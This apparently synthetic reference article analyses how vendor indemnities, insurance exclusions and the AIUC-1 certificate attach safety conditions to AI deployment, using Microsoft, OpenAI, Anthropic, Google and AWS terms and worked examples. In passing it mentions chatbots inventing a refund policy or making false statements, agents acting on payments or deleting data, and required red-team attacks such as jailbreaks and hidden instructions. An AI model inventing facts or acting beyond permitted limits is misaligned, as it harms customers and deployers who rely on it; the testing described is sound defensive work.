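# Coverage conditions as safety requirements for AI deployment

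## Liability protection for AI deployers and the conditions attached to it

A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own product or operations. Liability protection is any promise or rule that shields the deployer from the cost of a legal claim over what the system did. It can come from the vendor that supplies the model or service, from an insurer, or from a statute. The protection often depends on coverage conditions, which are things the deployer must or must not do, such as running a content filter, keeping test records, or staying within permitted uses. A deployer that breaks a condition may have to pay for a lawsuit alone, so some insurers, lawyers and policy researchers see these conditions as a way to enforce safe deployment without a regulator.

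In its Product Terms, the contract for its cloud services, Microsoft promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims over the output of certain AI products. This promise, called the Customer Copyright Commitment, has five conditions. Suppose a marketing agency builds a writing assistant on Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. The assistant puts several lines of a song into an advertisement, the agency publishes it, and the music publisher sues. The commitment would require Microsoft to defend the agency only if those conditions were met.

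Azure OpenAI can compare a model's output with known texts such as song lyrics, recipes and selected web pages. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, a help page for developers, this check is on by default, but customers can turn it off or set it to "annotate", which flags a match and lets the text through. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, a separate list that customers must follow, allows annotation for tools that write code if the customer obeys the licence that the software cites. For a writing assistant, the check must block matches.

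So if the agency met every other condition and left blocking on, Microsoft would defend it even if the filter missed the lyrics. If an engineer had switched the filter to annotation months earlier, perhaps because it kept blocking legitimate quotations, the agency would have to defend itself against the publisher at its own expense. The agency also has to prove which setting it used, because Microsoft asks for evidence of compliance when a customer hands over a claim.

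### Who faces the lawsuit

A person harmed by an AI system may be able to sue the deployer, the vendor or both. Air Canada, a deployer, had to honour a refund policy that its customer-service chatbot had invented. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, which had both built and deployed an AI search feature, over false statements from the feature that the company alleges cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites both cases and reports about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from 2024. The report comes from a coalition of insurers, academics and AI researchers led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that helps insurers price and cover AI risk and so has a stake in the market the report describes.

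Many companies are both customers and vendors of AI. Harvey, for example, sells law firms AI tools built on other companies' models, and it could be sued in either role.

An injured outsider can sue the vendor or the deployer, as the law allows, regardless of the contract between them. That contract, which the vendor drafts, determines which of them ultimately bears the cost. Microsoft makes the customer responsible for the design, development and use of any application or AI agent the customer builds. For what it calls High-Risk Use, where a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone or damage property or the environment, the customer must also defend Microsoft and pay its damages, even when the claim is that Microsoft designed the service negligently. No liability cap in the contract limits the amount. An indemnity, a contractual promise to defend another party against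 a claim and pay the resulting judgment or settlement, can therefore run from deployer to vendor as well as from vendor to deployer.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the leading AI companies cannot fully insure themselves against lawsuits, and that caps on vendors' liability shift the remaining risk to deployers and then to consumers. OpenAI, for example, reportedly has only about $300 million of cover.

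### Three sources of protection

A vendor's indemnity is the protection closest to the technology, and usually the narrowest. Microsoft's copyright promise covers intellectual property claims over output. It does not cover claims by someone the writing assistant defames or by a customer a chatbot misleads about refunds, so a promise of this type would not have helped Air Canada.

A liability policy typically pays for a legal defence and damages when an outsider sues the policyholder, but it is hard to know whether an existing policy covers a loss that involves AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mapped 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that losses from the same kind of technology fall under quite different policies. An invented legal citation looks like professional negligence, tampering with the documents that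 a model consults looks like a cyber intrusion, and a faked video of an executive looks like crime.

Much of the present cover is silent coverage, meaning the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Affirmative coverage instead names AI losses expressly. Many insurers now exclude AI through endorsements, which are forms that change the terms of a standard policy.

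Indemnities and insurance help pay an injured person's claim, but a statutory defence can defeat the claim and leave the person without compensation. A legislature can provide that a company certified against a recognised standard has a defence in court. Trout and colleagues also describe proposals under which a government would license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to test AI products. If a product passed, its developer or deployer would gain a legal presumption of having taken due care. Without such a law, a certificate carries much less weight. Under US common law, they write, it will almost never settle a negligence case on its own.

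### Conditions, prices and exclusions

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several ways insurers can influence policyholders' behavior: deductibles, premiums based on each firm's risk, monitoring, conditions on cover, and refusal to pay when a policyholder has violated the terms. With risk-based premiums, a careless deployer can keep its cover by paying more, whereas a condition makes cover depend on the deployer's conduct. An exclusion removes a type of loss from cover regardless of conduct.

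Contracts sometimes list what is in effect an exclusion as a condition. The fourth condition on Microsoft's list, for example, is that the claim must not allege trademark infringement. Our marketing agency could run every filter at its strictest setting and still fail to meet this condition, because it depends on what the claimant alleges.

A hypothetical example shows why insurers need such tools. Suppose the blocking filter costs the agency $20,000 a year in engineering time and lost output, and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 3% to 1%. If the agency is uninsured, the filter saves it an average of 2% of $2 million, or $40,000 a year, so it has good reason to run the filter. If the agency has full cover at a flat premium, the filter still costs $20,000 but saves it nothing, because the insurer would pay the claim either way. The tendency to take less care once someone else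 bears the loss is called moral hazard.

The insurer could charge $20,000 to a firm with the filter and $60,000 to a firm without it, before adding its own costs and profit. The $40,000 difference would restore the agency's reason to be careful. Another firm that would have to spend $50,000 on the filter would sensibly pay the higher premium and go without.

With a condition, that firm would keep the filter on. Breaking the condition would leave it to bear the whole average loss of $60,000 a year, because it would lose protection even against claims the filter could not have stopped. A condition is therefore stricter than a fair price, but only if the insurer finds out about the breach and refuses to pay. If the firm expects refusal in only one case out of five, breaking the condition costs it $12,000 a year on average, which is less than the filter costs. With these numbers, the condition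 gives the firm a financial reason to keep the filter on only if the chance of refusal is above one in three.

The other standard problem is adverse selection, in which an insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, so it attracts too many careless firms and drives careful ones away. If half the firms in the example run the filter and the insurer cannot see which, it has to charge everyone about $40,000. That is twice the careful firms' expected loss, so some of them leave, the remaining pool gets riskier, and the premium climbs towards $60,000.

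Trout and colleagues think this danger is high for AI agents. Two voice agents that give financial advice can look much the same to an underwriter even if only one has output filters and human oversight. CSIS similarly argues that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls they claim to have exist. A coverage condition can keep careless firms out of the insurance pool, but again only if someone checks that firms comply with it.

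Like insurers, vendors that indemnify their customers need to discourage carelessness, but they have fewer tools for doing so. An indemnity normally comes with the subscription, so the vendor has no separate premium to raise when a customer is careless and must rely mostly on the indemnity's conditions.

### A hidden channel

CSIS argues that, unless major legislation passes, legislatures will write very few of the rules that decide what American businesses can do with AI in 2027. It says insurers will write them instead, in filings with state insurance commissioners, standard endorsements and reinsurance contracts.

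The channel is hidden only in the sense that its rules are in contracts and policy forms and don't pass through a legislature or a public rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments. Anyone can read Microsoft's Product Terms on the web, and state commissioners review many insurance forms. CSIS cites a news report that commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. But commissioners oversee solvency and consumer protection, and they generally don't tell insurers which risks to take on.

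Deployers can easily miss changes to the terms that protect them. In June 2026 Microsoft deleted from its Product Terms the clause that named Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, as covered by the copyright promise. Microsoft's summary of changes omitted the deletion, as the licensing consultancy SAMexpert noted in that month's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026). Customers kept their protection because the separate mitigations page still listed the product, but those who read only the main contract could no longer tell that it was covered. Insurance terms are even harder to follow because signed policies are generally not public. Leung and colleagues therefore had to classify products by insurers' public statements, and they warn that marketing can differ from the contract.

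### Five tests for a coverage condition

A term that decides who pays for a lawsuit does not automatically govern how companies deploy AI. The yardstick for that is this reference's own, and no court or insurer applies it as a set. A coverage condition works as a deployment standard if:

1. it is specific enough to check;
2. deployers know it before they deploy;
3. someone checks it before a loss;
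4. breaking it costs more than keeping it;
5. enough deployers need the protection.

All five must hold for a condition to change what deployers do. A condition that meets all five could still require conduct that helps the insurer or vendor but does little for the public.

Microsoft's conditions range from very specific to very open-ended. The software's configuration records whether a filter blocks or annotates, but a judge may have to decide whether a customer used output that it "knows, or should know, is likely to infringe" someone's rights. A condition can also be easy to check but a poor measure of safety. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking whether it stops within a set distance. Both questions have clear answers, but only the second is a good test of safety.

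A condition can influence what a deployer builds only if the deployer knows about it in advance. Microsoft generally gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard on an existing service, while requirements for a new feature or use case can apply from its launch. Because the list of required safeguards is on a separate page, it can change while the Product Terms stay the same. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) for August concludes that a customer may need the version of the list that applied when the disputed output appeared.

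The copyright promise looks weakest at checking compliance before a loss. Microsoft asks for proof of compliance when a claim arrives, so an agency that nobody sues may never have to show anyone its settings. Cyber insurers, by contrast, used to rely on long annual questionnaires that policyholders filled in themselves but now scan policyholders' systems continuously for weaknesses, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout, who works for AIUC, wants AI insurers to scan continuously from the start.

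The cost of breaking a condition depends on the chance of discovery, as in the one-in-three calculation above, and on what the law lets a vendor or insurer do after a breach.

Trout and colleagues cite a Geneva Association report in which over 90% of business leaders expressed a need for insurance tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These answers are weak evidence of demand because they don't commit anyone to buying insurance. CSIS offers a stronger reason to expect pressure on deployers to get insured, noting that business customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. Evidence about the protection vendors offer points the other way. Berry (2025), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, judged that few customers will meet the conditions for Microsoft's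 copyright protection. If that is right, and the rest deploy the software regardless, they are already managing without the protection, and its conditions have little influence on them.

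## What AI vendors require before they defend a customer

The fifth condition of Microsoft's copyright promise takes the most work to meet. It requires customers who can adjust an AI product's safety systems, mainly on Azure OpenAI, to put in place every safeguard on a separate Microsoft list. The list does not apply to customers who use a Copilot with fixed safety systems. Microsoft adds that the list does not cover everything responsible use requires, because Azure OpenAI customers must also follow its Code of Conduct.

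### Microsoft's list of safeguards

Almost every application on the list needs a metaprompt, or system message, which is a standing instruction that the model receives with each user request. It must direct the model to prevent copyright infringement in its output. Microsoft supplies sample wording, so a developer can add it in minutes. It is easy to check that the instruction is there, but its presence doesn't guarantee that the model follows it.

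The customer also has to test its application for output that reproduces other people's content, using red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad output), systematic measurement or an equivalent method. It must address any "significant ongoing reproduction" the tests reveal, keep a report of the results and fixes, and give the report to Microsoft if there is a claim. Microsoft does not define "significant", set a sample size or specify how often to repeat the test. If a firm tested its assistant only at launch and switched to a newer model two years later, Microsoft could object that the report describes a different product.

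The filter requirements apply only to Azure OpenAI and depend on the use case, meaning "a major intended use of your application by your users". The text filter must block in writing assistants and in applications for journalism and other open-ended text, while tools for open-ended code generation may annotate instead of blocking. Both kinds of application also need a filter that blocks jailbreaks, which are attempts by a user to make the model ignore its instructions. Microsoft requires no filter for image generation, speech transcription with OpenAI's Whisper model, or any other use. An image generator can therefore satisfy the fifth condition with just the instruction and the test report.

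Some applications are hard to classify. An assistant that answers employees' questions from the company's own manuals produces text, but it may not count as "open text generation". If a company turned off the text filter because it assumed the assistant didn't count, it would learn whether Microsoft agreed only after a claim arrived.

Since May 21, 2024, Microsoft has also limited its coverage of output that its filter flags late. The filter normally checks text before the user sees it. Customers can instead use an asynchronous filter, which makes an application respond faster by showing text while the check is still running, so a match may turn up after someone has read it. Microsoft does not cover protected text flagged this way, and it covers late-flagged code only if the customer complies with the cited licence.

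Oddly, this means the marketing agency has no cover for the song lyrics if the asynchronous filter spots them a moment too late, but keeps its cover if the filter never spots them, provided the agency met the other conditions and had no reason to suspect copying. Microsoft presumably wants to discourage customers from trading screening for speed, but a more sensitive filter reduces cover for customers that have already made that trade.

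Since November 2023, GitHub's only requirement for its coding products has been that the customer either set the duplicate-detection filter to block or, in annotate mode, comply with the licences it cites.

These details come from an undated copy of the list. SAMexpert reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had last updated the page on March 20. Customers also have to watch the main contract for changes, such as the clarification of the responsible-use terms for output listed in Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* for November 15, 2026.

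The customer bears the burden of proof, so in practice it needs to keep dated records of its filter settings, metaprompt and tests for as long as someone might sue. Berry expected compliance to require additional services, spending and staff training.

### One setting on two assistants

Suppose a software firm runs two products on Azure OpenAI, a writing assistant and a coding assistant, and sets the protected-material filter to annotate mode for both. It meets every other requirement on the list.

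Like the marketing agency with its filter on annotate, the firm has no cover for the writing assistant.

Microsoft allows the coding assistant's filter to annotate matching code, and whether it defends a firm then depends on what the filter found and how the firm responded. Suppose the assistant writes a sorting routine and the filter cites an open-source licence that requires users to keep the author's copyright notice. If the firm keeps the notice and the author sues anyway, Microsoft defends the firm. If the firm removes the notice, it pays for its own defence. If the filter finds no match, the firm has no cited licence to follow, and Microsoft defends it even if the routine turns out to be a copy.

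If the firm merged the two assistants into one product without changing any settings, then on a plain reading of Microsoft's requirements it would lose its cover for code as well, because the text filter is set only to annotate. The requirements are cumulative, so an application must have the safeguards for all of its use cases, and cover for a piece of output depends on the safeguards in the application that delivered it. The firm could restore both kinds of cover just by switching the text filter to block.

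### How other vendors' conditions compare

The other large vendors also defend business customers against intellectual property claims over output. The terms are in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated November 13; Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*; and the service terms of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services.

| Vendor | Claims it will defend | Safety features the customer must use | Other ways to lose cover |
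|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure OpenAI) | Intellectual property claims over output | The listed metaprompt, tests and filters for each use case | Late-flagged text; no proof of compliance |
| OpenAI | The same, for its developer interface (API) and for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Any "relevant" citation, filtering or safety feature | Editing the output or combining it with other companies' products |
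| Google Cloud | The same, for unmodified output of listed paid services; also claims over Google's training data | Source citations, filters, instructions and other tools | Using the output after the rightsholder gives notice of a claim |
| AWS | The same, for listed Amazon services | Available filters and other tools, plus Amazon's instructions | Any use that breaches the agreement; missing records |
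| Anthropic | The same, for paid use; also claims over training data | None by name, but use must follow the contract and the Usage Policy | Claims that arise from the customer's edits, inputs or combinations |

All five vendors refuse to defend trademark claims over commercial use of output and withdraw cover when the customer knew or should have known the output was infringing.

Microsoft is the only one of these vendors that tells customers which filters to run and in which mode. OpenAI withdraws cover if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant feature. The customer has to work out which features are relevant, and it can break the condition by doing nothing. If OpenAI releases a new citation tool, the clause could apply to it from the first day, without the six months' notice that Microsoft usually gives. Because the clause also applies to the customer's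 users, a deployer could lose cover over something a member of the public did.

An older version of Google's clause, preserved in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, withdrew cover from customers who disregarded, disabled or circumvented Google's filters and other tools. The current clause also excludes customers who modify those tools, so a customer that lowers a filter's sensitivity because it keeps blocking harmless requests now has more reason to worry about losing cover. These exceptions apply to Google Cloud's promise about output, but not to its separate promise to defend customers against claims that Google's training data infringed someone's rights.

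Most of these vendors can refuse cover over a missing safeguard even if it had nothing to do with the claim. If the agency's engineer had disabled a jailbreak filter, and the song lyrics appeared in reply to an innocent request from the agency's own copywriter, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and AWS could all cite the disabled filter as a reason not to pay, even though it would have made no difference. AWS considers cause only for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the customer's own data. A customer that has fine-tuned a model loses cover only if the infringement would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic applies its exclusions only "to the extent" that the claim arises from the excluded conduct. However, it promises to defend only use that complies with its terms, so it could argue that even an unrelated breach puts the customer outside the promise.

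#### Permitted uses

The permitted-use rules go well beyond copyright. Anthropic requires customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them. A deployer that left this notice off its chatbot would be in breach, and its copyright cover could be in doubt. AWS withdraws cover whenever the customer's use of the service breaches the agreement. In a supplementary policy, AWS bans uses such as unlawful tracking, imitating a person's voice without consent, and deliberately getting around safety filters. So a customer of either vendor could lose its copyright protection for dangerous behavior unrelated to copyright.

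Google ties its cover less closely to its usage rules. Google Cloud bars customers from using its generative AI for clinical purposes or in services likely to attract people under 18, but its clause covering AI output does not list breaking these rules as a reason to withdraw cover. Google can still suspend a customer it suspects of breaking the age rule.

Vendors have some ways to check whether customers are following their usage rules before anyone sues. Anthropic's customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify how they use the service. AWS may run automated checks for prohibited uses and harmful content on Bedrock, which offers models from Amazon and other companies. Neither vendor promises to tell customers whether they still qualify for indemnity.

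#### Edited output and other companies' models

For the marketing agency, which edits every advertisement before publishing it, the rules on modification could matter more than the filters. Google Cloud covers only unmodified output. OpenAI excludes output that the customer modified, transformed or combined with products not provided by OpenAI. Read literally, the combination exclusion could rule out most claims, because deployers normally build the output into their own software. It also favours customers who stay within OpenAI's tools. Anthropic has a similar exclusion, but its "to the extent" wording should preserve cover when the copied passage came straight from the model and the customer edited only other parts.

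Protection also depends on who supplies the model, which may not be the company that bills the customer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells the Claude models on Bedrock under its own commercial terms. A deployer that uses Claude through Amazon must therefore seek a defence from Anthropic. Google Cloud likewise does not indemnify customers for other companies' models on its platform or for models that customers bring themselves. Its list of indemnified services covers Google's own model families, such as Gemini, Imagen and Veo.

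#### After a claim arrives

A customer can still lose its cover after a dispute starts. If the music publisher writes to the agency and the agency leaves the advertisement up, Google Cloud withdraws cover for that continued use. AWS excludes claims that arise after the customer receives notice to stop using the output. It also requires prompt written notice of the claim, control of the defence, cooperation, and enough records to judge whether the customer qualifies. AWS needs the customer's consent to settle, which the customer cannot unreasonably withhold.

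Anthropic is more forgiving about procedure. Late notice or poor cooperation releases it from its duty only if the lapse seriously harms the defence. Its customers can reject a settlement that would make them admit wrongdoing or take on continuing obligations.

### Whether the filters work

A deployer cannot learn from any of these contracts how much a required filter reduces the chance of copying. Microsoft gives no catch rate for the protected-material or jailbreak filters on its list, and the other vendors' indemnity terms include none for their filters.

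Filters could differ widely in how much protected text they miss. Suppose a writing assistant produces a million passages a year, of which 100 match protected text. One filter might miss 5 of these and another 40. The deployer meets the condition with either filter by keeping it in blocking mode. Microsoft then bears the cost of the misses, at least for customers that met every condition, which gives it a reason to improve the filter.

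A useful test of the filter would run the deployed application with the filter in its required mode, then count the protected passages that still reach users and the harmless ones that the filter blocks. Studies of how much protected text a model has memorised would not be enough by themselves, because the filter is separate software that screens the model's output. Microsoft requires customers to run a similar test on their own applications, but they keep the reports and hand them over only if there is a claim, so the results are not available as public evidence.

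It is hard for deployers to learn how strictly vendors apply their conditions, because none of the indemnity clauses requires the customer or the vendor to announce that a customer has asked for a defence. A vendor could accept or refuse such requests for years without other deployers finding out. If a refusal over a filter setting were published, deployers could better judge how seriously to take the conditions.

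### What the indemnities leave out

Like Microsoft's, the other four promises are limited to intellectual property. If a hiring tool turns away older applicants, or a chatbot gives advice that injures someone, none of the five vendors promises in these terms to defend the deployer. These are the standard terms, and large customers may be able to negotiate better ones privately.

The deployer could still try to recover its loss by suing the vendor for breach of contract, but that is difficult. Anthropic gives no warranty that its output is accurate, excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and limits its remaining liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' terms, describes a general cap at Google Cloud that is also tied to 12 months of fees.

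Suppose a deployer pays Anthropic $4,000 a month and loses a $1.5 million defamation case over something its chatbot wrote. Even if it proves that Anthropic broke the contract, it can recover at most $48,000. Anthropic could also argue that the judgment is an indirect loss, for which it owes nothing. If the deployer had lost a copyright case of the same size and met the conditions for indemnity, Anthropic would owe the full $1.5 million, because its cap on damages does not apply to indemnities. AWS also exempts its output indemnity from any cap on damages.

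Customers must also defend Anthropic against claims over their inputs, or over use that violates the Usage Policy, and the same exemption means there is no cap on what they may have to pay. This duty covers claims of every kind, including injury, so it is broader than Anthropic's duty to defend customers.

Vendors usually offer less protection, or none, for products still in testing. OpenAI and Google exclude these products from their indemnities, and AWS covers only generally available features. Google Cloud limits its liability for pre-release products to $25,000, or the ordinary cap if lower, with exceptions for matters such as fraud. OpenAI also excludes by name Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

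#### AI agents

The problem is greatest with agents, because they act as well as write. Google Cloud makes the customer solely responsible for supervising its AI agents and for their actions and tasks. It also states that these actions "are not Generated Output", so the output indemnity does not cover them. If an agent copies a newspaper article into a client newsletter and sends it out, the text is model output but the sending is an action, and Google's terms do not settle which of the two would decide a claim.

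OpenAI makes customers responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf, and for overseeing them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. AWS makes customers solely responsible for any transaction, dispute or payment liability when they use its tool for agents that make payments. It also tells customers to test, monitor and add safeguards, such as human approval, where appropriate.

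These are sensible rules for deploying an agent, but they don't work as coverage conditions. The vendor doesn't cover damage the agent causes, so a deployer that fails to supervise it has no protection to lose. The deployer already has a reason to be careful because it bears that loss, and the indemnity gives it no further reason.

#### Changes in 2026

During 2026 the vendors extended their indemnities to more products, but the kind of claim they cover stayed the same. On August 20, AWS added the AWS DevOps Agent and the AWS Security Agent to its indemnified services (ConductAtlas, 2026). AWS will defend the customer, subject to the usual conditions, if the DevOps Agent writes a script that copies another company's code, but the indemnity does not apply if the agent deletes a client's database.

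Microsoft's promise grew in the same way. It excluded custom-built Copilot services at first and was later extended to Azure OpenAI for customers that had adopted the required safeguards. The 2026 list included Copilot Studio. Customers' duties have also grown. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, barring customers from using them for high-risk activities or emergency calls.

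## What insurers exclude and what they require

Vendors' indemnities protect a deployer only against intellectual property claims. In a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, reported in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), patent and copyright claims together made up about 23% of AI-related lawsuits. If a chatbot injures or defames someone, the deployer would normally turn to its general liability policy, the standard business insurance for when a company injures someone or damages their property or reputation.

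Until recently, general liability policies did not mention AI, so any cover for it was implicit, or "silent". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO) introduced three optional endorsements that exclude generative AI. ISO, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that most US general liability insurers build on. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares the change to insurers' move twenty years ago to begin excluding hacking losses from standard policies.

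### The exclusion forms

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it removes if generative AI is the source |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and, in a company's advertisements, copyright infringement. Suppose a kitchenware shop's chatbot tells one customer to microwave a sealed jar, which explodes and burns her, and tells another that a rival shop sells stolen goods. CG 40 47 would remove the shop's cover for both claims, while CG 40 48 would remove it only for the rival's defamation suit. CG 35 08 would matter more to a manufacturer that used generative AI to design a faulty ladder.

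CG 40 47 excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. Both the quoted phrase and the definition are open to dispute. If a shop manager asks a chatbot to draft a cleaning rota and a customer slips on a wet floor, the insurer could argue that the fall arose out of the rota. A camera system that sorts good parts from bad on a production line produces no text or images, but its classification of each part might count as a response. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would read such exclusions.

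The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for three other types of policy, which cover claims over executives' decisions, faulty professional work and the management of employee benefits. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so, as CSIS points out, an allegation alone could trigger it. If a client sued the marketing agency over a misleading advertisement and claimed that a chatbot wrote it, the insurer could refuse to pay even if a copywriter had written it.

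The agency could not avoid this exclusion by giving up AI because, according to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to identify AI content from someone else, such as a freelancer. It also applies to claims over the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures, so writing careful rules for staff does not exempt an agency.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

Insurers generally have to file a new form with state regulators before they can attach it to ordinary policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the groups involved. The news site The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests made by subsidiaries of large insurers. Neither number shows how many policies contain an exclusion.

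AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, and it obtained permission to exclude them, but it says it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected insurers to quickly add some form of AI exclusion to most types of policy, though she thought competition for customers might hold some back.

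As of December 2026, insurers have the forms and in most cases permission to use them, but nobody has published a count of the policies that include them. Lyons still calls the ISO endorsements optional. Business policies usually last a year, so an insurer that adopted an exclusion in the autumn will not have added it to all its policies yet.

CSIS also offers a chart of 14 AI risks against eight types of business policy as evidence of a retreat. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded unless the customer buys a tailored addition. It is weak evidence of a recent change because it is adapted from a fact sheet the broker Aon published in 2023, before the ISO forms existed. Many of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, a policy for company directors would not normally pay for a product recall, whatever caused the fault.

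Lam defends exclusions by arguing that they let an insurer keep the rest of a customer's business. An underwriter who cannot exclude a risk that nobody knows how to price might refuse the customer altogether. Verisk has an interest in this argument because it supplies the forms, but the argument is reasonable. The kitchenware shop is better off with a policy that covers fires and falls but not its chatbot than with no policy.

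Insurers can also restrict cover for AI losses without excluding them, by setting a sublimit that caps payment for those losses at a fraction of the policy's usual maximum. A shop with $5 million of cover, for example, might have only $250,000 for losses caused by its chatbot.

### Why insurers withdraw

Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria from a 1982 book by the actuary Baruch Berliner. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst one could be, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums can be both adequate and affordable, and whether the maximum payout is enough for customers. The last two are whether the coverage is consistent with public policy and whether it is legal.

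Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied the nine criteria to generative AI and found serious failures only among the five about losses. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the summary of the same study, lists the three that stand out: worst possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. CSIS lists the same three in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. The Geneva Association is more hopeful about loss frequency, and expects enough claims to learn from in the medium term. It warns that its ratings are subjective and open to debate.

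An insurer's worst possible loss can be very large because many deployers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $2 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, or $20 million. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $40 million in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that all the claims would come from one defect in a shared model, which has a 1% chance of appearing in any year. The average cost is still $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2 billion in the other. It would need to hold far more capital for the same premium income.

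An insurer that does not know the average loss has to guess at the premium. If an underwriter knows that a customer has a 1% yearly chance of a claim, but not whether the claim would cost $200,000 or $20 million, the fair premium could be anywhere from $2,000 to $200,000. To show how widely losses vary, CSIS compares the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes both losses to systems that confidently generate false content, but that does not describe a copyright dispute. Losses probably vary much less within any one kind of claim, and insurers could price each kind separately once they have enough data.

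The information gap leads to moral hazard and adverse selection. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in cover than other firms were, which is consistent with early adverse selection. Insurers may not know which customers use AI. CSIS reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters in London, surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that insurers collected little data on this.

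In the Geneva Association study, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine contrasts insuring AI with cyber insurance, where an underwriter can learn a good deal from public data. Most AI systems run inside a company, where outsiders cannot see them. They also change after the policy starts, so it is hard to choose when to judge them.

Coverage conditions mainly help insurers learn more about a customer. The Geneva Association suggests that insurers write model audits, outside certification, incident reports and limits on use into their policies. These terms would do little about a defect in a model that thousands of deployers share, so insurers limit what they pay for that risk.

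Older types of AI are easier to insure. A system that only predicts or classifies, within fixed bounds and on known data, makes errors that an insurer can measure in advance, whereas a chatbot's errors are harder to measure because users can ask it almost anything.

### AIUC-1

A few insurers now sell affirmative coverage. AIUC, the start-up that led the work by Trout and colleagues, publishes its requirements in the most detail, in a private standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The security executive Lenny Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate gives a company access to AIUC's insurance, so it is a condition of getting cover. The wording of the policy determines whether a company that later lost its certificate would also lose its cover.

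AIUC attached the standard's text to its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. At least every three months, expert testers must try to make the agent give harmful answers, stray outside its purpose, invent facts, or fail in ways described in the company's own list of risks. They must also test its tool calls, the commands it uses to operate other software such as a payment system. The standard also calls for attacks on the agent at least quarterly, including jailbreaks and instructions hidden in the text it reads.

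Outside auditors check the company's other safeguards once a year. AIUC itself accredits those auditors, runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate. Even so, outsiders examine the agent before anything goes wrong, which Microsoft's copyright promise does not require.

#### Access, logs and human approval

The access rules limit an agent to the data required by its task, its role and the user's role. The company must restrict the agent to approved services and set alerts for attempts to use others. It should also review, at least quarterly, which employees can change the system's behaviour.

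The company must log what the agent does and produces, where the law or its contracts permit, in enough detail to investigate an incident. *Log model activity*, a copy of an earlier release on the compliance website myctrl.tools, lists this as mandatory but protection against tampering as only supplemental. Under that release, a company could therefore have met the logging rule with records that an employee could edit after an accident, which would have been less useful to an insurer in a disputed claim.

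AIUC treats human approval before a sensitive action as a supplemental control that the company may select. Flagging risky output for human review and giving staff a way to intervene in real time are also optional. In AIUC's example of an agent that might pay an unauthorised refund, the safeguards are a list of approved tools, limits on the number or size of transactions, and a record of each tool call. An airline could therefore hold a certificate for an agent that pays refunds without anyone reviewing them, as long as the agent stayed within its limits.

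That may be sensible for $50 refunds, since a person who approves hundreds of them a day will soon stop reading them. It is harder to defend for large or irreversible payments. Jia and colleagues recommend that insurers require human oversight, but AIUC's standard requires less.

#### What a certificate leaves open

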